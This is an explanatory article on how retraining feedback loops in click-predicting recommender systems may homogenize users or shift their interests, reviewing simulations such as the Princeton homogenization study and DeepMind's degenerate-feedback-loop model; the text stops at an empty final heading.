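# Retraining feedback loops in click-optimizing recommender systems: can a system that looks only at the next click still change what users want?

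## How a click-predicting recommender works and how retraining closes the loop

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show each user from a large stock of posts, videos, songs, products or advertisements. Social feeds, shops and streaming services all rely on such systems. In the usual design, a statistical model estimates how likely the user is to click each item, and the system puts the items with the highest estimates at the top of the screen. Engineers then retrain the model by refitting it on newer records of what users did. Those records are reactions to items that an earlier version of the model chose, which creates a feedback loop. People disagree about whether this loop changes users, partly because the typical recommender is myopic, meaning that it ranks items by immediate response and gives no weight to anything that happens afterwards.

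### From candidates to clicks and back

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that now ranks most of the feed traffic on LinkedIn, a professional network with 1.2 billion members. When a member opens the feed, several sources supply candidate posts, and the model scores a batch of them, typically 512. For each post, it estimates the probabilities of a like, a comment, a share and a "long dwell", which means staying on the post beyond a time threshold that depends on the type of post. The system combines these probabilities into one score, with a weight for each action, then sorts the posts by score and applies some business rules.

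Other feeds have much the same core. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, write the score that Instagram's feed gives a candidate c, leaving some complications aside, as

s(c) = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + … ,

where each p is a predicted response and each w its weight. X (2026) uses a weighted sum too, in the code it released for its "For You" feed. There the model predicts fifteen actions, including clicks, replies, reposts and time spent on a post, and also blocks, mutes and reports, which carry negative weights and push a post down.

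After ranking the posts, the system logs each impression (one post shown once to one member) and what the member did. This log supplies the next round of training data, so today's recommendations can affect the model that makes tomorrow's. LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily on new interactions. The production version of X's ranking model, *Phoenix*, trains continuously on real-time data, according to the model's documentation.

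The log does not record how a user would have reacted to a post the system never showed. It also over-represents highly active members, who dominate LinkedIn's daily data. Hertel and colleagues have so far found no evidence that daily training on such data makes the model worse for less frequent members. This is reassuring about accuracy, but it does not show whether anyone's tastes have changed.

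None of these feeds strictly maximizes clicks. Advertising comes closer. *Decoupled Entity Representation Learning for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025) describes a training set built to predict click-through rate, the share of impressions that end in a click. Its model produces representations of users and ads, and is trained further each day on new data. Still, "click" is a fair shorthand for the responses all these systems predict, because nearly every term in their scores estimates the user's immediate response to an item.

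Much of the research on recommenders ignores the retraining loop. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods offline, on logged data, without updating the model. They also searched for studies that tested a remedy for bias over repeated rounds of retraining, in simulation or on live users, and kept 24 of the 347 papers they started with.

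### Predictors, bandits and planners

A click predictor takes a user and an item and estimates the probability of a click. The simplest way to use one is greedily, by always showing the item with the highest estimate. *Exploratory creative pre-ranking* (2026), a paper on choosing advertisements, describes one deployed model of this kind as "a deterministic point predictor with no exploration". With greedy selection, an item whose first estimate is too low may never be shown enough to correct that estimate.

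A bandit algorithm addresses that weakness. It repeatedly picks among options, learns from each response, and balances trying uncertain options against using known good ones. In Thompson sampling, a common version, the algorithm randomly draws a plausible click rate for each option and shows the option with the highest draw. The range it draws from is wide for items with little data and narrows as evidence comes in, so little-known items still get shown sometimes.

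The distinction between myopic and long-horizon systems concerns something else, namely which rewards count. Write r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the clicks on successive showings. A long-horizon recommender maximizes the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ,

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later clicks are worth. Engineers usually train such a system by reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning from the consequences of a sequence of actions. At γ = 0 only r₁ remains, and the recommender is myopic. An ordinary bandit sits slightly awkwardly here: it does accept a worse click now for the sake of later ones, but only to learn about the user. It treats her click rates as fixed facts to discover, and puts no value on changing them.

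### What can shift

"Recommenders change users" can mean at least three things. A user's tastes may change, so that she responds differently to the same item. Her behavior may change while her tastes stay the same, because she is shown different items. For example, someone who sees only thrillers watches thrillers. Or the makeup of the user base may change, because some people leave and others join.

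Aggregate click data mix changes in individual users with changes in who stays on the service. Suppose a service has 100 equally active users, half of whom click 80% of what they see and half 40%. The overall click rate is 60%. If half of the 40% group quits, the rate rises to about 67%. On a dashboard, the rise would look like growing enthusiasm, although no individual user has changed.

Statisticians have names for two of the three changes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) write x for the user and y for the response. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), or which users appear. Their example is a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), or how a given user responds to given content. For this, they point to evidence that exposure to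 a fake news story makes people rate it as more accurate. When an algorithm's own outputs cause either shift, they call it auto-induced distributional shift. The term doesn't imply that the change is bad, since it also covers intended effects, such as a collision alarm altering its own data by making drivers brake.

A finer classification comes from Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, who sort loops by the part of the decision process that a decision feeds back into:

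- A sampling loop affects who is there to receive the next decision. Users who get poor recommendations leave.
- An individual loop affects the person: what she reads moves her opinion.
- A feature loop affects the system's record of the person. Time spent on a topic goes into her profile, and it depends on how much of that topic the system offered, whatever her real interest.
- A model loop affects the training data, because only the items that the system showed yield a response to learn from.
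- An outcome loop affects the response itself before anyone records it. In lending, a high predicted risk leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier. In a feed, a place at the top may itself draw the click.

Several of these feedback loops can run at once, and their effects differ in direction. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and one item, which the system recommended to anyone whose predicted interest exceeded one half. In the sampling version, users who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers came from each group in proportion to its current share. The less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps. In the individual version, opinions moved toward whatever the system recommended, and the two groups drifted to opposite ends of the opinion scale. In the feature version, by contrast, the system started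 out underestimating one group's interest, and the accumulating click records removed the error. These results follow from rules the researchers wrote into the simulation, so they are not evidence about real platforms. They do show that the effect of a feedback loop depends on which kind of loop it is.

### A worked example with two topics

Suppose a user clicks items on topic A with probability 0.60 and items on topic B with probability 0.50. Her tastes change as she clicks, so each click on A raises her click probability for A by 0.01, and each click on B raises her click probability for B by 0.03. The recommender predicts both probabilities correctly and greedily shows the topic with the higher one.

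The recommender shows A every time. If her click probability for A is p, each showing has probability p of raising it by 0.01, so on average a showing multiplies p by 1.01. After 20 showings, the expected probability is 0.60 × 1.01²⁰, or about 0.73, while B remains at 0.50. On average, her taste for A has grown by more than a fifth, although the rule only selects the item with the higher click probability and includes no goal of changing her taste.

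Her taste would have moved just as far without retraining, because a frozen model that kept predicting 0.60 would also have shown A every time. Retraining raises the estimate for A as she becomes more likely to click on it, so any other topic needs a higher click probability to replace it. A new topic with a click probability of 0.65 would have beaten A at the start but would lose to it by the twentieth showing.

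Now compare total clicks. Showing A for 20 rounds yields an expected

0.60 × (1.01²⁰ − 1) / 0.01 ≈ 13.2 clicks,

and showing B for 20 rounds yields

0.50 × (1.03²⁰ − 1) / 0.03 ≈ 13.4 clicks.

(The formula ignores the ceiling of 1 on a probability, which makes no visible difference here.) B starts out behind, but each click on it raises the chance of another three times as much as a click on A does. By the eleventh showing, a user shown only B clicks more often than a user shown only A, and from 19 showings onward B is ahead on total clicks as well. Showing B repeatedly is therefore rewarded, but the greedy rule cannot act on that reward, because the first showing of B gets a tenth of a click less than A on average and the gains all come in later rounds, which the rule does not count. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present but hidden from the learner.

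A system that maximized clicks over 20 rounds would choose B, and so might a company that ran both policies side by side and kept the one with more clicks. Choosing B would yield less than 2% more clicks, but it would raise the user's probability of clicking B from 0.50 to about 0.90.

### Russell's claim and the myopia objection

The best-known statement of the worry is in *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He writes that social media algorithms typically maximize click-through, and that a click maximizer does best if it can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than by showing people what they like to click. More predictable users, he argues, bring in more revenue because it is easier to supply them with items they will click. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.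 The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes the passage and calls the claim "pretty bold and surprising".

The argument needs both of its steps. Predictability alone earns a click maximizer nothing, since a user who reliably ignores everything is perfectly predictable and worthless to it. What pays is a user who reliably clicks things the system can find. (For a system that engineers score on the accuracy of its predictions, the user who ignores everything would be ideal.)

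The objection is that a myopic recommender has no incentive to change users, because the benefit would come from later clicks. Engineers fit its model to predict only the next click, and a rule then picks the item with the highest prediction, so neither step takes later clicks into account. Krueger and colleagues agree that myopic learners have no incentive to cause a shift in their data, because such a shift can improve only future performance. But they add that making a learner truly myopic is harder than it looks, since a process that tunes or selects learners by their results can reintroduce an incentive to improve future performance. They also note that hiding an incentive from a learner does not prevent the behavior, which "may still occur incidentally".

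That second qualification matters in the two-topic example. At the start, a forecaster who always bets that the user will click on A is wrong 40% of the time; after 20 showings, the forecaster is wrong 27% of the time. The user has become more predictable, as Russell describes, even though the system isn't rewarded for making her so. The objection therefore defeats his explanation but not his prediction. The two accounts differ on the direction of the change. A greedy system pushes the user further the way she already leans. A system rewarded for later clicks would look for whatever part of her taste is easiest to move, which in the example is B, and would accept worse results at first in order to move it. The drift is the same in kind, but only the second system does anything like steering, so the remedies differ. Removing the reward for later clicks would stop the steering but leave the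 incidental drift untouched.

Arguments about "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" often confuse three separate questions. The first is whether a shift occurs, and whether it is in users' tastes, in their behavior or in who uses the service. The second is whether an optimizer gains from the shift, whether that is the recommender itself or the process that selects and tunes it. The third is whether anyone has observed the shift on a real platform. A simulation can show that a shift follows from certain assumptions without showing that any optimizer has an incentive to cause it, and a proof that an incentive exists doesn't show that any company's software has acted on it. *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for such effects as mixed, and notes that almost every paper seems to use its own definitions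 and that the conclusions vary with them.

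## Users with fixed tastes who still become more alike: the Princeton simulation of 2018

The simplest way to look for an effect of the feedback loop is to simulate users whose tastes cannot change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) did this at Princeton in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, presented at the RecSys conference in October 2018. Algorithmic confounding occurs when a platform fits a model to users' choices as if those choices reflected taste alone, although its own earlier recommendations also shaped them. The simulated users' tastes stayed fixed, yet they increasingly consumed the same items as one another, and the effect was stronger when the platform kept retraining.

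Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, give an example with two users, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the recommender first shows both of them dramas. Both respond well, so the retrained model recommends more drama, and both respond well again. The system never collects the data it needs to tell the two users apart, so it treats them as if they had the same taste.

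### How the simulated users choose

The simulation has 100 users. Twenty numbers describe each user's tastes, another twenty describe each item, and the match between them determines the item's value to that user, which stays the same throughout. Chaney and colleagues split this value V into two parts,

V = P + Q,

where P is what the user can judge in advance and Q is what she would discover only by consuming the item. On average, P makes up 98% of V. The recommender has access to neither.

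At each step, the system ranks the items for each user, and she takes the one with the highest value of

n^(−0.8) × P,

where n is the item's position in the list. The first factor stands for the well-documented tendency to click what comes first. It equals 1 for the top item, about 0.57 for the second and about 0.16 for the tenth. Suppose the top item has a known value of 0.10 and the tenth has a known value of 0.60. Their scores are 0.10 and about 0.095, so the user takes the top item, although she knows that the other is worth six times as much to her.

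A user in this model already knows 98% of an item's value, so the system influences choices almost entirely through the order of the list. The researchers chose the exponent to approximate measured click rates on ranked lists, and report that their results held for other exponents.

Users take exactly one item per step and never take the same item twice. Ten new items arrive at each step, and the system mixes them into everyone's list to represent things people find without a recommender.

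### Six recommenders and two training schedules

Chaney and colleagues compared six ways of ranking items. A popularity recommender gives everyone the same list, ordered by how many users have taken each item. Content filtering estimates how much a user likes each item attribute and recommends items that match. Social filtering recommends what a user's connections have taken, in a network the researchers built to connect users with similar tastes. Matrix factorization represents each user and each item as a short list of numbers, fitted so that multiplying a user's list by an item's list reproduces past choices. The other two are benchmarks: a random recommender and an "ideal" one that ranks items by their true value to the user.

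Each recommender ran on two schedules. In the single-training version, users spent 50 start-up steps seeing only new items in random order, then the system trained once and ran for another 50 steps. In the repeated-training version, start-up lasted 10 steps, and the system retrained on all past data at each of the remaining 90. The results are averages over ten random seeds.

Chaney and colleagues also write that each simulation runs for 1,000 time intervals, but both schedules add up to only 100 steps. The 1,000 is probably the number of items, at ten per step for 100 steps. Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) read the design this way in *T-RECS*, where they rebuilt the simulation with 100 steps and 1,000 items.

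### Measuring how alike two users are

The main measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two users have both taken by the number that at least one of them has taken. If one user has taken items 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another has taken 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of six items, so the index is 2/6, or about 0.33.

People with similar tastes should end up with similar items, so Chaney and colleagues subtracted the index that the same two users would have reached with ideal recommendations. If the two users above would then have shared only one item out of seven, the ideal index is about 0.14 and the excess is 0.19. Homogenization in this study means a positive excess.

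The result also depends on which users the researchers compared. In the main analysis, they paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender's fitted parameters. In a second analysis, they paired users at random to see whether the whole population was becoming more alike.

### What retraining did

When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference then faded. This is probably because users never take an item twice, so they work their way through the top of a fixed list. When the recommenders were retrained at every step, the difference kept growing for all of them except the random one, without a matching increase in users' utility, the value they got from the items they took.

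The random pairs showed the same pattern across the population. Popularity rankings homogenized users most, followed by matrix factorization and social filtering at similar levels. Content filtering homogenized them least, though still more than the ideal.

The two schedules also differ in ways other than retraining. In the repeated version, the first model was trained on 10 steps of start-up data instead of 50, and users then received recommendations for 90 steps instead of 50. Some of the extra homogenization could come from the smaller amount of start-up data or the longer exposure.

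Users who did worse relative to an ideal recommender tended to be those who had become most like their nearest neighbor. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with minority tastes lose out because a model with few dimensions describes them badly. The link between lost utility and similarity is a correlation across simulated users, and a poor fit could produce both. The phrase "decreases utility" in the paper's title refers to a shortfall from the ideal recommender, which no company could build. Chaney later made this point herself in *Recommendation System Simulations* (2021) and urged researchers to compare systems that companies could deploy.

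The researchers also tracked the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally users' choices fall across items. It is 0 when every item attracts the same number of users and approaches 1 when a few items attract nearly all of them. It can move independently of the Jaccard index. Take four users and four items, and let each user take two:

| Who takes what | Jaccard index with nearest neighbor | Gini coefficient |
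|---|---|---|
| Two users take items 1 and 2; the other two take items 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All four users take items 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Every user in the table has the same consumption as another user. The top row describes a population split into niches, and the bottom row describes one that concentrates on popular items. The simulation produced a milder version of this contrast. Matrix factorization and content filtering homogenized users by similar amounts, but consumption was more unequal under matrix factorization.

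The simulation cannot show that recommenders change preferences, because it assumes that preferences are fixed. Chaney and colleagues acknowledge that recommenders may not change underlying preferences, especially over short periods, and limit their claim to behavior. The makeup of the user base cannot change either, since the same 100 users stay throughout. Only the items they choose change, along with the data used to train the next model.

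In the simulation, every user clicks one item per step whatever the system shows her. The total is therefore always 100 clicks per step, and no recommender could raise it by making users more alike.

### A replication, and a change to one line of code

T-RECS is an open-source package for simulating recommenders. Lucherini and colleagues tested it by reconstructing the Princeton study from its published description, without the original code, and ran 400 trials of each recommender instead of ten. Their results broadly matched the original. Homogenization was much greater with repeated training. After a single training, it rose for most recommenders and then fell or rose more slowly, and the random recommender stayed close to the ideal.

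The replication supports the original a little less than this suggests. The published description left some details open, such as whether a new item stays in a user's list after its first appearance, so the team tried many versions and kept the one whose results came closest to the original's.

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), from the same group, report in *Simulation as Experiment* that they first mistakenly paired users by their true tastes instead of by the recommender's fitted numbers. The mistake affected only one line among hundreds, but it reversed part of the finding. With true-taste pairs, matrix factorization and content filtering made users *less* alike than the ideal recommender did.

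Both ways of pairing are reasonable, as Winecoff and colleagues say, but they measure different things. Pairing by fitted numbers selects people who get similar lists because the model already treats them as similar. A high overlap between them shows that the model makes the people it groups together more alike than their tastes warrant. Pairing by true taste shows whether people who really are similar end up with the same things, which may not happen if the recommender is imperfect. The random pairs in the original study avoid this problem, so the finding that the whole population became more alike is better supported than the finding about neighbors.

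The Jaccard index is also limited because it counts only identical items. Lucherini and colleagues imagine two users, each loyal to a different creator. If the creators gradually drift toward each other's style, the users' consumption becomes more alike, but the index stays at zero because they still share no items. In an extension of the simulation, the team let creators shift toward whatever users had just consumed. This feedback loop between creators and audiences narrowed the range of items each creator produced under every recommender, including the random one.

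In a later paper, Chaney also warns that small changes to the assumed choice rule may drastically alter a simulation's results. She adds that leaving out other routes to items, such as search or a friend's suggestion, exaggerates the recommender's influence. She cites an estimate that at least 75% of product browsing on Amazon would probably happen without recommendations. Her simulation represents these routes by mixing in new items at random, while later simulations, such as the one in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), let users bypass the recommender at a set rate.

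Concentration, at least, also appears in simulations built differently. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026), Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach started from four real datasets of films, music and product reviews and retrained each algorithm over 50 rounds. Their simulated users pick at random from a list of 30 recommendations, so taste matters only through the starting data and the lists the algorithms build from it. The Gini coefficient rose for nearly every algorithm, but by very different amounts. The neural models they tested generally led to less concentration than the linear ones, and one even made consumption steadily more equal on the smallest dataset.

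### Items that become popular by luck

If early data steer later recommendations, then chance events at the start may decide which items succeed. Burghardt and Lerman (2022), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, tested this with 4,000 simulated users and 200 items. A "teacher" model sets the true probability that a user takes an item when the system offers it:

probability = β + (1 − β) × match,

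where the match depends on her tastes and the item's features, and β is the chance that she takes the item for reasons unrelated to either. A "student" model, which uses matrix factorization, tries to learn these probabilities from the users' responses. At each step, it offers each user one item she has not seen, and then retrains. The student starts with responses for only 0.1% of user–item pairs, or about four per item.

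A stripped-down version shows why luck matters. Suppose the student describes each user by one positive number and each item by one number, and predicts appeal by multiplying them. A user's number scales all her predictions equally, so it cannot change their order, and a greedy system offers everyone the same item. Which item that is depends on the few responses the student started with. The full simulation used five numbers per user, which allows some personalization, but a similar problem remained. Halfway through a run under the greedy policy, an item's popularity was an unreliable guide both to its true appeal and to its popularity in another run, and the larger β was, the worse the guide. (Burghardt and Lerman normally drew new tastes for each run, which would itself make runs differ, but they report much the same results when they kept tastes the same.)

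The researchers then had the system sometimes offer a random item, a simple form of the exploration used in bandit algorithms. Items' popularity became much more consistent between runs and closer to their true appeal, and the student's prediction error fell to a small fraction of the greedy system's. Users also took more items at any given point in the run. When the researchers let β vary at random across users and items, the increase in items taken became very small but remained statistically significant.

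Tastes are fixed here too, and the system eventually offers every user every item, so the policies differ only in the order in which users consume items. The greedy policy concentrated attention on a few items and got fewer clicks as a result, so a company that compared the two policies by clicks would keep the one with some randomness.

### Correcting the data for the loop

While Burghardt and Lerman changed what the system shows, Krauth and colleagues changed how it learns from what it has shown, using a method they call CAFL ("causal adjustment for feedback loops"). Ordinary retraining pools the data from all steps as if the steps were independent, but the feedback loop makes them depend on each other. CAFL aims to estimate how a user would rate an item if someone chose the recommendation without regard to her history.

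In the setup they analyze, past ratings influence the next recommendation only through the fitted model, so it is enough to weight each rating by the inverse of the probability that the model would show that item. Suppose the system shows a user drama 90% of the time and science fiction 10% of the time. Each drama rating gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and each science fiction rating gets a weight of 10. Over 100 showings, each genre has a total weight of about 100, as if the user had seen them equally often.

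The weights don't work when a probability is zero, which happens when a system never recommends the same item to the same user twice. In those cases, CAFL uses ratings from steps at which the item could have been recommended.

In simulations, CAFL predicted ratings more accurately than ordinary retraining. On a benchmark with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, adapted from the Princeton simulation, it cut the mean squared error from 2.00 to 1.82, while the best earlier correction reached 1.90. In most of the other tests, a model trained on ratings of randomly chosen items did better than CAFL.

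That randomly trained model also serves as a control that the Princeton study lacked. It recommends the items it predicts users will like, but its training data do not depend on its recommendations, so there is no feedback loop. Krauth and colleagues could compare the same kind of model with and without the loop, and they measured how much the recommended items overlapped across all pairs of users. In an environment built from MovieLens film ratings, the loop increased the overlap and CAFL reduced it. In their version of the Princeton environment, the loop reduced the overlap and CAFL increased it.

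This is the most serious challenge to the 2018 result. It suggests that matrix factorization can make recommendations more alike even without feedback, because of its own structure or the amount of data it has. It is also hard to reconcile with a preliminary test by Chaney and colleagues, who found that reweighting the data both reduced homogenization and raised utility. The studies are not directly comparable, since Krauth and colleagues measured what the system recommended and Chaney and colleagues measured what users took. Still, the Princeton study shows that users with fixed tastes can become more alike under a regularly retrained recommender, though it is less clear how much of that the retraining causes.

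CAFL's guarantee holds only under certain conditions. Showing an item to one user must not affect any other rating at that step. Every user–item pair must have had some chance of appearing, which a purely greedy system would not ensure for items that arrive after a random start-up phase. A user must also respond to an item in the same way whenever she sees it, which is the same assumption of fixed tastes as in the Princeton simulation. Krauth and colleagues sketch an extension in which tastes vary over time, but only with the date, not with what the system has shown the user.

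## A model of interests that move with every click: DeepMind's degenerate feedback loops

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, dropped the assumption that tastes are fixed. They modeled a single user whose interest in an item changes each time the system shows it to her, and studied how far her interests would drift under different recommenders. They concluded that under mild conditions the drift has no limit, and that the recommender can only speed it up or slow it down.

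### How each showing moves interest

The user's interest in item a at step t is a number μₜ(a), which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. She clicks an item that the system shows her with probability

σ(μ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ)).

This is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. Her interest in the item then changes:

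μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) + δ(a) after a click,

μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) − δ(a) after no click.

Each item has its own fixed drift, δ(a). Interest in items the system doesn't show doesn't change. An "item" can also be a whole category, such as a sport or a film genre.

Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate when they move without limit away from where they began. They measure the distance ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ by squaring the change in interest for each item, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1,

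lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞,

which means that the distance exceeds any bound at some point, though it may come back. They are strongly degenerate if

lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞,

so that the distance eventually passes any bound for good. Someone who steps left or right on the toss of a coin is weakly but not strongly degenerate: she wanders as far as you like, but keeps returning to her starting point.

### Why interest runs away

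Both of the main theorems concern one item that the system shows forever. For weak degeneracy, write F(μ, x) for the probability that the next change in interest is at most x when interest is μ. Theorem 1 requires F to be continuous at x = 0, and a threshold m such that

F(μ, 0) < 1 whenever μ ≥ m, and F(μ, 0) > 0 whenever μ ≤ m.

In words, interest at or above the threshold always has some chance of rising, and interest at or below it always has some chance of falling. This is enough for weak degeneracy because a long enough streak of moves in one direction would carry interest out of any band around its starting point. From anywhere inside the band, such a streak has at least some fixed, nonzero probability, so it will eventually happen if the system never stops showing the item.

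Strong degeneracy takes a steady push as well as luck. Write f̄(μ) for the average change in interest at μ. Theorem 2 adds the conditions that no single change exceeds some fixed size and that, for some ε > 0,

f̄(μ) > ε for all large enough μ, and f̄(μ) < −ε for all μ far enough below zero.

Interest then goes to +∞ or −∞ with probability 1.

Under the click rule above, the average change per showing is δ × (2σ(μ) − 1), which is about 0.0076 when δ = 0.01 and the interest μ is 2. Over 10,000 showings, an average change of at least this size adds 76 or more, while random variation in clicks typically shifts the total by less than 1. The average change also increases as interest grows, because clicks become more likely. When interest is below zero, the user mostly ignores the item, and each time she does, her interest falls further.

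Interest need not behave this way. Jiang and colleagues also worked through a case without randomness, in which the change in interest is a linear function of its current level:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b.

For any k other than 0, the solution is

μₜ = (μ₀ + b/k)(1 + k)^t − b/k,

so each showing multiplies the distance between interest and the balance point −b/k by 1 + k. If k lies between −2 and 0, the distance shrinks and interest settles. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.2, for example, it settles at 2 from any starting point. If k is positive, the distance grows exponentially. With k = 0.1 and b = −0.2 the balance point is again 2, but a user who starts at 2.1 reaches about 13.7 after 50 showings, and one who starts at 1.9 reaches about −9.7. (Below −2, interest overshoots the balance point by more each time.) Whether it is safe to keep showing an item therefore depends on a number that describes the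 user, and the researchers assume its value rather than estimate it.

### Five recommenders compared

The main simulation uses the random click rule. The system has 100 items and shows five of them at each of 5,000 steps. Initial interests range evenly from −1 to 1, drifts range evenly from −0.01 to 0.01, and the reported speeds are averages over 30 runs.

About half of the drifts are therefore negative. For those items, a click lowers interest and a non-click raises it, so interest tends back toward zero. Jiang and colleagues write that, by Theorem 2, interest in every item goes to infinity, but these items don't meet the theorem's condition on the average change. Theorem 1 does apply to them, but the weak degeneracy it establishes can mean little in practice. At δ = −0.01, interest ends up within a few tenths of zero nearly all the time, and the chance that it is 3 or higher at a given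 step is less than one in 10¹⁹⁰.

The researchers measured the speed of degeneration as ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ / t. From fastest to slowest, the recommenders were:

| Recommender | How it chooses the five items |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Knows every item's drift and shows the items with the largest |
| Oracle | Knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the items she likes most |
| Thompson sampling | Shows the items with the highest randomly drawn click rates |
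| UCB (upper confidence bound) | Shows items it has never shown, then those with the highest click rate so far plus a bonus for having few showings |
| Random | Picks at random |

The oracle is a myopic recommender with perfect predictions. It starts by showing the five items the user likes most. If one of them has a negative drift, her interest in it falls as she clicks, and it slips down the ranking. Items with a positive drift climb and stay. Although the oracle's rule doesn't use drift, it ends up showing five self-reinforcing items. The two bandits, Thompson sampling and UCB, use only click records and narrow her interests in much the same way. Both treat click rates as fixed. *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences* (2021) cites earlier work showing that UCB may not be the best policy when preferences reinforce themselves.

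The narrowing also increases clicks. At the start, the user clicks about 3.6 of her five favorite items per step, and by the end she clicks nearly all five. In the Princeton simulation, no recommender could raise total clicks by changing what users consumed. In this model, changing the user's interests does raise clicks, and the myopic oracle gets those extra clicks even though it gives that effect no weight when choosing items.

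The optimal oracle selects directly for change. In the long run, the distance grows at each step by about the square root of Σδ², summed over the items the system keeps showing. The five largest of 100 drifts would give about 0.021 per step, but the oracle keeps the first five positive drifts it finds, which should give about 0.013.

Jiang and colleagues add that the optimal oracle maximizes long-term clicks, but it does not under their own click rule. An item with a large drift may start at an interest of −0.5, where the chance of a click is 38%. Interest then falls, on average, each time the item is shown, but the optimal oracle keeps showing it. The researchers report that interest both fell and rose a long way under this recommender. Since half of the initial interests are negative, users should end up ignoring about half of the items it shows.

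A system that planned for clicks would instead look for large drifts among items the user already likes. Its advantage over the myopic oracle would be modest, because in this model planning mainly makes the change happen sooner. Raising the user's interest from 0.95 to 3, the level at which she clicks 95% of the time, takes about 600 showings at a drift of 0.005 and about 300 at a drift of 0.0095. After that, both systems get a click almost every time.

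The speeds also exaggerate the differences between recommenders. Each one shows items 25,000 times in 5,000 steps. If every showing moved interest outward by 0.01, the total movement would always be 250. A recommender that showed only five items equally often would move interest in each by 50, for a distance of about 112. One that spread its showings evenly over 100 items would move interest in each by 2.5, for a distance of 25. But moving interest from 0 to 2.5 already raises the chance of a click from 50% to 92%, and going from 2.5 to 50 can add only eight percentage points more.

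### Why a little noise speeds up the oracle

Jiang and colleagues next made the oracle less accurate by adding a random number to each interest before ranking the items. A little noise sped up degeneration, even though it made the system less likely to show the user's favorites. Only larger amounts slowed degeneration.

For example, item A might have an interest of 0.9 and a drift of 0.002, and item B an interest of 0.5 and a drift of 0.009. An exact oracle with one slot to fill shows A, and interest in A grows by about 0.0008 per showing. Interest in B would grow by about 0.0022 per showing, but the oracle never shows it. With some noise in the ranking, B gets a few showings and can overtake A. With a lot of noise, the system spreads its showings over so many items that interest in each one moves slowly.

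Something similar may have happened on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which ran a campaign boosting clips of celebrities urging viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user after one clip. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomized comparison of 200,000 users in which the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. The effect lasted for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the clips revealed an unmet demand for celebrity videos, and that the recommender then supplied more of them. If so, a small amount of forced exploration strengthened the feedback loop, as noise does in the simulation. But the exploration would have uncovered a taste that users already had, whereas noise in the simulation finds the items for which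 taste grows fastest.

### Adding new items

Even random choice moves interests without limit when the pool of items is fixed, because the system keeps showing every item. As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues propose limiting how many times the user sees any one item, which requires a steady supply of new ones. A system that shows five items per step and never shows one more than ten times needs a new item every two steps, so the pool must grow at least in proportion to time.

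They tested pools of 100 + 5t^η items over 10,000 steps. Under random choice, the effect on an item from the original pool is easy to calculate:

| Growth of the pool | Items at step 10,000 | Expected showings of an original item | Largest shift from that many showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (η = 0) | 100 | 500 | 5 |
| Square root (η = 0.5) | 600 | about 128 | about 1.3 |
| Linear (η = 1) | 50,100 | about 6 | about 0.06 |

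In the simulation, square-root growth in the number of items was enough to nearly halt the drift under random choice, though the expected number of showings kept rising slowly after step 10,000. It was almost enough under UCB, while Thompson sampling needed linear growth. Both oracles degenerated at every growth rate. New items help only if the system shows them, and under the plain oracle, a new item arrives with an interest of at most 1 and cannot displace one whose interest has already reached 10.

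Some platforms do make room for new items, for commercial reasons. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing service, has used Thompson sampling to choose which new posts to try. It also adds a bonus to a post's ranking score,

α / √(1 + β × impressions),

which shrinks as the post accumulates showings. Together with changes that made the models less biased toward old posts, these methods raised impressions of fresh content by 350%. In a long-running experiment, users who could see new posts were more engaged than users limited to old ones. The number of successful content providers also nearly doubled in a year.

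These results concern engagement and the spread of attention among providers, and don't show whether users' own interests stayed broader. New posts can also belong to old topics, so a user may never see the same photograph twice and still see kitchens every day. If users' interests are in categories rather than individual posts, as the DeepMind model allows, the remedy requires the number of categories to keep growing, and adding posts doesn't ensure that.

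### What the result depends on

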